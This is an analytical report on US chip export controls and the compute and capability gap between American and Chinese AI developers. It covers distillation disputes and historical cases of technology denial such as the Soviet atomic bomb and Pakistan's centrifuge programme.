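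Even the listing may not block every sale. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing could block sales at all, because it omits a footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. BIS replied that its other rules already cover AI chips wherever they are made. A separate rule would extend listings to the listed companies' affiliates, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) delays it until at least 10 January 2027.

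Prosecutors have been more active. The two departments say they have charged 17 defendants under the Trump administration, in six investigations involving chips worth billions of dollars.

### Rented chips and old chips

Renting may have given Chinese firms more compute than smuggling did, and it was legal for most of this period. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could be raising China's AI compute by over 60%. If so, rented chips would provide more than a third of the AI compute Chinese firms use. Rented chips are also often in large clusters, which suit pretraining. This may be why Kimi's developer reportedly does most of its pretraining on Nvidia chips abroad.

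The November rule has already disrupted this business. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have frozen related loans.

Chinese firms also keep the chips they bought while sales were legal, but these matter less as the world's supply of AI chips grows. If the total computing power of the world's AI chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a stockpile that provides a tenth of it now will provide about 1.5% two years later, even if every chip still works.

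### How many chips China can make

A growing supply of Chinese chips would be harder for Washington to stop, but the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates that Huawei's chips would provide only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These estimates use deliberately generous assumptions, with Huawei producing 800,000 AI chips in 2025 (double the highest public estimate), 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. CFR attributes the gap to controls on chipmaking equipment, which have left SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei relies on, stuck with an older production process.

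The 2027 figure implies extraordinary growth at Nvidia. If Huawei's chips did not improve, Nvidia's output would have to rise 12.5-fold in two years for Huawei's share to fall that far. If Nvidia's output grew 2.6-fold a year instead, Huawei's share would be nearly 4%, which is still very small.

Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, are much more worried. They calculate that China's several hundred older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, can almost certainly produce millions of high-end dies in 2026. A die is the piece of silicon at the heart of a chip, and Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two, so 2 million of those chips would need 4 million dies. The estimate therefore conflicts with CFR's numbers less than it seems to. They disagree with CFR mainly about what happens next. They expect Huawei to print enough chips to contest American leadership unless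 the United States and its allies stop China from buying, upgrading and servicing these machines.

### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium's scenarios combine these routes. In the first, President Trump makes a deal with China that lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the second, the US government enforces the limits on renting, stops the smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium runs each scenario with a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chipmaking, and measures the gap as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms.

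| Policy | Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | Weak | 7-fold | 5-fold |
| Looser | Strong | 7-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict | Weak | 12-fold | 17-fold |
| Strict | Strong | 12-fold | 5-fold |

If the compute installed in the United States is the same under both policies, strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms with about 42% less compute in 2027 than the looser policy does. That is close to what King's estimate would suggest if Chinese firms lost all their rented chips.

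By 2030, Chinese chip production affects the compute gap as much as American policy does. If the American total is 100 units of compute, Chinese firms would have about 6 under strict enforcement and weak production. Either strong production or looser policy alone would raise that to about 20, and both together would raise it to about 33. Strict enforcement therefore makes the ratio of American to Chinese compute 3.4 times as large if China's chipmakers struggle, and 1.7 times as large if they succeed.

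Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep the United States from committing to either.

A single licensing decision can change these numbers a lot. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues) estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China and there was no smuggling. Approving the B30A, a Blackwell chip Nvidia designed for China, would cut that to less than 4 times. The 31-fold ratio is larger than Rhodium's partly because it counts only one year's new chips, while an installed total includes chips China acquired under looser rules.

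### The case against the controls

Critics say the controls help China's chipmakers. Tech Policy Press argues that Huawei has benefited most, because the controls protected it from foreign competition and gave it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Huang argues that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology.

If that is right, Chinese production would be strong under strict enforcement and weak under looser rules, and Rhodium's gap in 2030 would be 5-fold under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a larger lead in 2027, 12-fold instead of 7-fold. That early lead could be decisive if AI systems are building their successors within a few years, as Anthropic expects, but worth much less in a long contest.

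But American sales might not hold back Chinese chipmaking this much. Beijing is trying to do without American chips for its own reasons, and Rhodium expects it to keep doing so under a muddled policy as well. Chip controls also give Huawei more customers, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit what it can make for them. Huawei probably already has more demand than it can meet, so better machines would help it more than extra customers would. Congress may soon tighten both kinds of control, since bills on each are likely to be attached to the year-end defence legislation.

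The other complaint, argued by the technology policy think tank ITIF (2025), is that chip companies need worldwide sales to pay for developing the next generation of chips. ITIF noted that the restrictions on the H20 had cost Nvidia $5.5 billion. That is only about 5% of the data center revenue that Nvidia reported for a single quarter in November 2026. Adamson and colleagues add that while factories can't keep up with demand, a chip sold to China is one that somebody else can't buy. In that case, Nvidia loses little by selling the chip elsewhere. ITIF's argument will be stronger if supply catches up and Nvidia needs more customers.

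### Countries and developers

All these ratios compare countries, or one country's chips with the chips that the other country's firms can use, so they don't measure the gap between individual laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Rhodium's American total includes chips in the United States that no AI laboratory uses, and omits chips that American companies run abroad.

Suppose the United States has 1,200 units of compute and China has 100, a 12-fold gap. If the largest American developer has 200 units and a Chinese developer has 10, the gap between them is 20-fold. If the Chinese government gave half the country's compute to that developer, it would have 50 units, and the gap would shrink to 4-fold. This would leave the rest of China with much less compute for serving users, but a government that cared mainly about having one frontier model might accept that.

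The difference matters because compute for frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If each developer puts the same share of its compute into its largest run, the size of the follower's largest run lags the leader's by about 10 months with a 4-fold gap and about 22 months with a 20-fold gap. The follower's models need not be that far behind. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rated the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors but only level with China in AI models.

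## How far can efficiency make up for fewer chips?

Efficiency has let Chinese developers stay only about four to eight months behind the best American models with roughly a tenth of the training compute. It has probably not made up for the whole difference in chips, and much of the saving comes from following leaders who pay for the experiments that show what works. Chinese developers are the best available test of how far efficiency can go because China has excellent engineers but only about a sixth of America's AI compute.

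### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 is a believable cost for one training run. DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero imply that V3's pretraining took about 2.7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, which is within the range of rental prices that Denain and Wu use, pretraining would cost about $5.3 million.

But Heim and Huang point out that the reported cost of V3 leaves out staff, earlier experiments, data and setting up the cluster. If final runs took the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at MiniMax and Z.ai, the research computing behind V3 cost $25 million to $45 million.

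DeepSeek also had many more chips than the 2,048 that trained V3. Heim and Huang say it had Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s and a reported 50,000 H800s, besides whatever it rented. The 50,000 figure is uncertain because estimates of DeepSeek's stock vary widely, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. Running that many chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $880 million. Heim and Huang suspect that DeepSeek needed a lot of compute to discover, by trial and error, the methods that later saved compute.

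R1 is the more impressive case. Epoch AI estimates that it took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses 4 × 10^25 for o1, the OpenAI model it nearly matched. For o1, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built on its earlier model GPT-4o and used little extra compute in post-training. GPT-4o was seven months older than V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, seven months of progress shared by the whole field would explain about a factor of 4 of the tenfold gap in compute, leaving a factor of 2.5 for everything else.

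DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the company as behind on efficiency. Heim and Huang quote him as saying that it needed twice the compute to get the same results, and that learning less from its data doubled this again, to four times. He was presumably comparing DeepSeek with the leaders' latest methods, whereas R1's tenfold saving is relative to a model already on sale.

### V4, Kimi K3 and V4.1-Flash

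DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that it trained on 33 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives

6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

for pretraining, about three times as much as V3. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is 6.6 × 10^25.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek therefore reached that level with perhaps a seventh of the compute. If efficiency across the field improves tenfold a year, eight months of progress would explain a factor of 4.6. DeepSeek needed at most a small efficiency advantage of its own to make up the rest, and the estimate of GPT-5's compute is too rough to establish even that.

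DeepSeek puts V4-Pro closer to the frontier, at three to six months behind on reasoning. By CAISI's reckoning, the scores that DeepSeek published would make it only two months behind. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science, public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME (competition mathematics, public) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
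| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

V4-Pro nearly matches the American models on tests with public questions but falls well behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident. Scores on these public tests are also close to the maximum, which hides differences between strong models. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, but it chose its tests before seeing the scores.

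Three months later, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It is the largest open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token, and new methods and data made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. Moonshot evidently used that gain to build a bigger model, much as Amodei expected American companies to do.

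Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). It also beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena. K3 ranked above Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text comparison and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk, who co-wrote *The Lithography Loophole*, announced that China had caught up. He said K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

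Hacking tests gave a very different result. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in an average of 20 cases, while K3 did so in none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten tries.

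DeepSeek followed in September with V4.1-Flash, a model a third the size of V4-Pro. The evaluator Artificial Analysis ranks it above V4-Pro at about a quarter of the price per token, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026). Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rereads 500,000 saved tokens 100 times. DeepSeek would charge $0.15 for this outside peak hours, Moonshot $15 for K3, and Anthropic $25 for Claude Opus 5.

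Prices like these don't show that Chinese developers are many times more efficient, because the models differ in capability and the companies differ in profit margin. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both could solve. V4-Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This is a useful but modest advantage. American companies also use efficient methods when they build small models.

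### How far behind are they?

The estimates disagree, partly because they cover different models and dates. Epoch AI's estimates use its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The British estimate comes from AISI, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The last row is a Bloomberg Intelligence calculation in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026).

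| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| CAISI | V4-Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4-Pro on reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| The Decoder | Open models, by AISI's estimate | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
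| 凤凰网 | Best Chinese and American scores on LiveBench, September 2026 | 3%, down from 15% early in the year |

The gap looks larger in index points than in months. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since late 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap should mean a lag of about seven months, but the measured lag is four. It is probably shorter because the frontier moves in jumps, and the lag is counted from the date a leader first passed the follower's score, often by a wide margin.

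The 3% gap understates the difference between the models. V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's best model 83.4, so DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points. LiveBench scores also cannot exceed 100, so the gap would eventually shrink in any case. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Osawa reports in *DeepSeek's Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* that the October update has since brought V4.1-Flash closer to the frontier. But these comparisons all use public models, and Heim and Huang note that leading American companies keep their best capabilities private.

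### Inventing and copying

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could still compete at the frontier. Such a developer could invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs. Any of these would narrow the gap only if it helped a developer with few chips more than one with many.

Inventing faster is the only one of the three that could put the follower ahead. Scarcity may encourage invention, since a failed idea wastes less compute when training runs are small. DeepSeek developed its compressed attention (MLA) and GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each rollout with others for the same task. But Epoch AI thinks invention, if anything, favours the leaders, because experiments take compute and some gains grow with scale. The leaders can also use whatever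 DeepSeek publishes.

Other teams can copy a new method quickly. A small academic team used limited public information to build something close to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Their version scored 80% on a standard measure, against 90% for the original, and used about half the compute. After OpenAI announced o1, several companies built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

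In these cases, knowing that something was possible, and roughly how, saved followers much of the search. They still have to work out the details and complete a training run of perhaps three months while the leader moves ahead. Research spending at MiniMax and Z.ai suggests that followers can't skip the search altogether. Leaders also copy followers, and researchers move in both directions. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying helps followers enough to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

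### Training on the leaders' outputs

Distillation helps the follower most, because a leader has little to learn from the answers of a weaker model. The follower first collects questions, ideally ones with answers that a program can check. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the replies along with any working they show. It throws out the wrong or badly written ones, then trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining replies token by token, just as in pretraining. The loss for each token is

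−ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

so a student that gave that token a 10% chance has a loss of 2.3, and training that raises the chance to 80% cuts the loss to 0.22. After enough examples, the student tends to solve new problems in the teacher's way.

In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on answers from OpenAI's o1. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), they selected about 5,000 answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples. A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

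A richer form of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher writes "Paris", the student also learns that "Lyon" had a small chance and "banana" almost none. A company can easily do this with its own models, but a customer who buys answers from a rival usually gets only the text. DeepSeek trained separate V4 specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match their probabilities on text that the single model had written.

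DeepSeek has also published results for distilling R1 into smaller models, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The training set had about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens, or 4 billion tokens in all. One pass through them with a model of 32 billion parameters takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, a five-thousandth of what R1 took. A hundred H100s could do it in under six hours. Epoch AI gives these scores:

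| Model | Active parameters | AIME (hard competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition mathematics) | GPQA (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

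The 7-billion-parameter student scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only 69% as high on GPQA. A small student can learn a way of working through problems more easily than it can store a teacher's knowledge. The six hours of training also don't include the compute that Alibaba had already spent pretraining the Qwen models.

Because of this unevenness, the saving depends on which abilities the follower wants. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. For a broad range of abilities, it guesses that the saving is only several-fold. Its other evidence includes Olmo 3, an open model that beat rivals of its size with a sixth of their training tokens, partly because of distillation. A distilled model may also do well on the tests its trainers had in mind and poorly elsewhere. To reason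 well across many kinds of task, it usually needs its own reinforcement learning, which takes chips.

Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't close the whole gap. It doesn't rule out that they could, particularly if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

### The accusations of 2026

Early in 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale. Toner (2026) summarises Anthropic's account, the most detailed of the three, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This broke Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid using Claude to train competing models without permission.

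MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges. If each contained 10,000 tokens, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1. Anthropic charges $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5, so they would cost at most $2.5 million. That is very cheap for training data that Epoch AI thinks could meaningfully improve a model.

People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, according to AsiaOne, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, told the Senate that there was strong evidence of distillation, but that it was unlikely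 to be the main factor and could not copy a model wholesale. She stressed that Chinese scientists are innovative and that companies also lose secrets to hackers and departing staff.

Toner's point about copying holds because a model's outputs show what it can do, but not its architecture, its data mixture, the tasks it was trained on or how engineers kept its cluster running. A student model trained on those outputs can come close to the teacher, but its developer doesn't learn how to build the next teacher. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. But a leader that kept every method secret would still pass on some capability by selling access to its models.

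K3's poor results in hacking may be an example of this dependence, and The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain them. The public versions of the American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so an outsider would struggle to collect examples of that skill. K3 did best in areas such as web design, where those models answer freely. However, Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking.

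### Why has the lag stayed roughly steady?

One explanation is that Chinese developers have better methods, which offset a growing shortage of chips. Another is that the shortage is smaller than it looks because they smuggle and rent chips. A third is that matching an existing advance takes fewer resources than making it first.

A steady lag is less remarkable than it seems. If a follower always has the leader's current methods and the gap in compute stays the same, then

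lag in years = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth in the leader's effective compute)

If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve tenfold, effective compute grows 50-fold, and a follower with the same methods but a tenth of the chips would be about seven months behind. If methods improve only threefold a year, the lag would be about ten months. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months. The close match is partly luck, given how uncertain these growth rates are, but it means Chinese developers could have held their position by keeping up with the leaders' methods, without being any more efficient. A follower that had to find all its methods alone might, by the feedback equation, have a hundredth of the leader's effective compute, which would double the seven-month lag to 14 months.

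This, Liang's remarks and the small difference in cost between V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 mini all count against the idea that Chinese developers have better methods. The role of extra chips is harder to judge. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 6 index points higher than the May 2025 version of R1 but took only about 45% more compute to train, so bigger final runs can't explain much of the improvement. But smuggled and rented chips could have provided compute for experiments and rollouts, which such estimates mostly leave out. Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that the lag has been steady because the overall gap in compute has been steady too.

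The largest part of the answer is probably that following takes fewer resources than leading, and extra chips let Chinese developers follow this closely. Several observations could test this. If Chinese developers have better methods, one of them should sooner or later reach an important new capability first, whereas a follower should slow down as it nears the frontier and runs out of things to copy. If the lag grew after the leaders stopped selling access to their best models, while Chinese compute held steady, that would point to distillation. If the lag grew after the November rule cut off rented chips, while access to American models stayed the same, that would point to hidden compute.

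The last of these tests has already begun, but it will be some time before the result is clear. Under the formula above, halving the follower's compute adds only two or three months to the lag, which is hard to detect when the measured lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

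## What happened when states denied rivals know-how or hardware?

States that denied rivals know-how or hardware usually delayed them by years, sometimes decades, but seldom stopped a determined rival for good. In the best-known cases, the rivals stole or bought most of the designs they wanted, then lost time learning to build from them.

The table compares four cases. Its last column gives each rival's lag or the length of its effort. Denial may not account for all of that time, because the rival might have been slow anyway.

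| Case | What other states withheld | What leaked | What still held the rival back | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Bomb designs, good uranium ore | The plutonium bomb design and about 10,000 pages of technical material | Building a nuclear industry | 4 years behind the United States |
| Pakistan's centrifuges | Enrichment technology | European centrifuge designs, a Chinese bomb design | Precision parts and practice | About 10 years from theft to a usable bomb |
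| Soviet computers | Advanced computers, chipmaking equipment | IBM designs and software, hundreds of machines | Reliable mass production | About 7 years behind IBM in 1972 |
| Chinese fighter engines | Western engines and the methods for making them | Foreign components and technology | Reliability | Over 30 years to power its best fighter |

### The Soviet atomic bomb

During and after the Second World War, the United States tried to keep its bomb designs secret and, with its allies, to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. The Soviet Union therefore lacked both know-how and material, and stealing the know-how helped it get around the shortage of material.

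A nuclear bomb needs a critical mass, which is enough uranium-235 or plutonium to sustain a chain reaction. The simplest design fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. But uranium-235 is hard to separate from ordinary uranium, and with poor ore the Soviet Union would have needed more time and money to get enough of it. The alternative is implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core of plutonium. Squeezing helps because

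critical mass = constant / density²

so a core at twice its normal density needs only a quarter of the material. A reactor can make plutonium from uranium, and Soviet ore was good enough for that. Plutonium doesn't work in the simpler design, so a country that wanted to use it had to master implosion.

The implosion design acted like a compute multiplier, and it also let the Soviet Union use a material it could produce itself. Two physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, separately gave the design to Soviet intelligence. The second copy was valuable because the leaders of the Soviet project worried about disinformation and had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. Other spies supplied plans of an enrichment plant and small samples of material. The United States itself published an official history, the Smyth Report, five days after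 bombing Hiroshima, and Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve.

The Soviets still had to build a whole nuclear industry. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that this took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, the American programme they were copying. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb project two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked whatever the spies brought them. Holloway's estimate seems more plausible, since checking a design usually takes less work than inventing one. If he is right, perfect secrecy would have lengthened the Soviet lag behind the United States from four years to six or seven. That delay might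 have mattered a great deal, because Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, apparently in part because he thought his bomb would deter the Americans.

### What the stolen papers left out

Dennis attributes the four years partly to tacit knowledge. He draws on a 1995 article by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi about its role in nuclear weapons design. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives their definitions. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot.

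The first atomic bomb designers badly underestimated how much know-how they would need. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists hadn't taken seriously.

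According to Dennis, it later took American laboratories about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, only about 50 people in the country had reached that level. Computer simulations were too imprecise to replace judgement. Designers were often content if a test came within 25% of the prediction, and they had to know from experience which small changes to a design would matter. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if people stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill could die out, and the world would in a sense have "uninvented" them.

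The closest thing to an experiment took place inside the United States. Livermore, the country's second weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's documents, and its first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device. Dennis blames a lack of tacit knowledge. But Livermore had also chosen unfamiliar designs and materials, and an experienced team might have failed with those too.

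Britain's record suggests that tacit knowledge mattered less than the size and urgency of a bomb program. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war Britain employed Klaus Fuchs, one of the two physicists who had given the Soviet Union the implosion design. The Soviet Union had to work from his documents. Yet Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. The United States had stopped helping Britain in 1946, and Britain had less to spend.

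Tacit knowledge made the bomb harder to copy from stolen documents. War on the Rocks quotes the former American defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as writing that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." But a rival can also acquire such knowledge by hiring people who have it. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, usually needed someone who had already built one at Berkeley. Iran seems to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist in the same way to teach its engineers how to make fast detonators.

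A rival that can't hire anyone with the skill can relearn it by trial and error, as the Soviet Union did. Dennis therefore calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower". The historical record supports him more than it supports Carter. Tacit knowledge did limit what a spy could take, but this mainly delayed the rival.

The obstacle also shrinks as a technology matures, because engineers build the skill into a product and a rival then needs only the product. Laboratories once needed a technician with "golden hands" to get the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, to work at all, but now they buy a machine that does it.

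### Pakistan's centrifuges

Pakistan got an experienced person along with centrifuge designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of URENCO, a European company that enriches uranium. He took URENCO's designs home at the end of 1975.

A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, and its rotor must withstand those speeds for years. Pakistan could not make many of the parts, so Khan's buyers ordered special steel, vacuum equipment and electronics from companies in Europe and elsewhere. They found many willing sellers, partly because export rules at first covered complete centrifuges better than their parts.

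Most accounts say that Pakistan could build a bomb by the mid-1980s, about ten years after the theft. Stricter controls on parts would probably have delayed it further. Khan needed to take the designs only once, but a plant with thousands of centrifuges needs a steady supply of components, and each order gave a government another chance to intervene.

Dennis cites news reports that in 1982 China also gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. He thinks this help did little to speed up the programme, because Pakistani engineers still had to learn to build what the blueprint showed. His claim is hard to check from outside, and a design can keep a country from making an expensive mistake even if it saves no time.

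Neither Iraq nor Libya ever got a bomb. Iraq had engineers but lacked the best equipment, so it fell back on calutrons, magnetic separators that the United States had used in the 1940s. The method was well known but extremely slow, and after a year of operation the American machines had produced only enough uranium for one bomb. Libya tried to buy the equipment without having the engineers. Khan promised it a complete system for making nuclear weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it.

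### Soviet computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. Its lists later covered advanced computers and chipmaking equipment.

The Soviet Union had designed good computers of its own, but in the late 1960s it decided to copy IBM's System/360. A compatible machine could run IBM's software, which was far easier to copy than the hardware. IBM began delivering the 360 in 1965, and the Soviet bloc's first copies appeared in about 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

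Soviet factories had plenty of Western equipment. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) lists what American intelligence agencies believed the Soviet bloc had acquired, legally or illegally. The list includes hundreds of machines for preparing silicon wafers, many hundreds more for making circuits on them, and complete computer systems with their software. If the Soviet Union had combined all the chipmaking equipment, it could have made all the microelectronics its military needed.

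The hard part for the Soviet Union was combining what it acquired. The same study suggests several reasons why it might have struggled to use this material. Military designers had little incentive to innovate, the acquisition effort was so large that material didn't always reach the people who had asked for it, and secrecy kept scientists and engineers apart. Factories that did get the right machine still needed pure chemicals, spare parts and workers who knew how to run it.

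This is the closest of the four cases to AI, since the software leaked almost completely and the hardware remained the bottleneck. It is also the case where the effect of the controls is hardest to judge. A planned economy that gave factories little reason to improve quality might have fallen behind even without an embargo. Copying also guaranteed a lag, because Soviet engineers couldn't start imitating each new IBM machine until it came out.

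### The Bucy report

By the 1970s, American officials were openly debating whether to control products or the knowledge of how to make them. The Pentagon put the question to a group of executives and officials led by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments. The group studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as chips. It concluded in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), known as the Bucy report, that the government should above all control design and manufacturing know-how.

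They reasoned that a product gives its buyer only what that product can do, whereas know-how lets the buyer make more of the product and then improve it. A government also can't take know-how back once someone has released it.

Bucy's group ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, were the most effective, followed by licences that came with extensive teaching. Product sales without detailed instructions ranked near the bottom, and trade exhibits came last. Effectiveness depended on how actively the seller taught the buyer. The group thought that taking a product apart rarely revealed how its maker had designed and produced it. Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* gives an example of what a turnkey factory could do. Western companies had built a truck plant on the Kama River, and the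 Soviet army used its trucks to invade Afghanistan in 1979.

The Bucy report supported restricting some hardware as well as know-how. The group wanted to keep controls on products with direct military uses and on "keystone" equipment, such as the one special machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line. They also worried about large computers, because a buyer could secretly use one for military work and would gain trained users just by having it. By those standards they would certainly have controlled the machines that make AI chips, and probably the chips too. They were most concerned about manufacturing know-how, which today has more in common with making chips than with training models.

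Most of the subcommittee members also had a commercial interest in the answer. They came from companies such as Boeing, General Electric and Intel, which would benefit if the government let them sell more products without long waits for licences.

Bucy's group expected any lead to be temporary, because a leader has to find each small improvement itself, while a follower benefits from both its own work and whatever know-how spreads. The group therefore advised the government to guard breakthroughs most closely, since few people understand them at first, and to expect little from withholding routine improvements.

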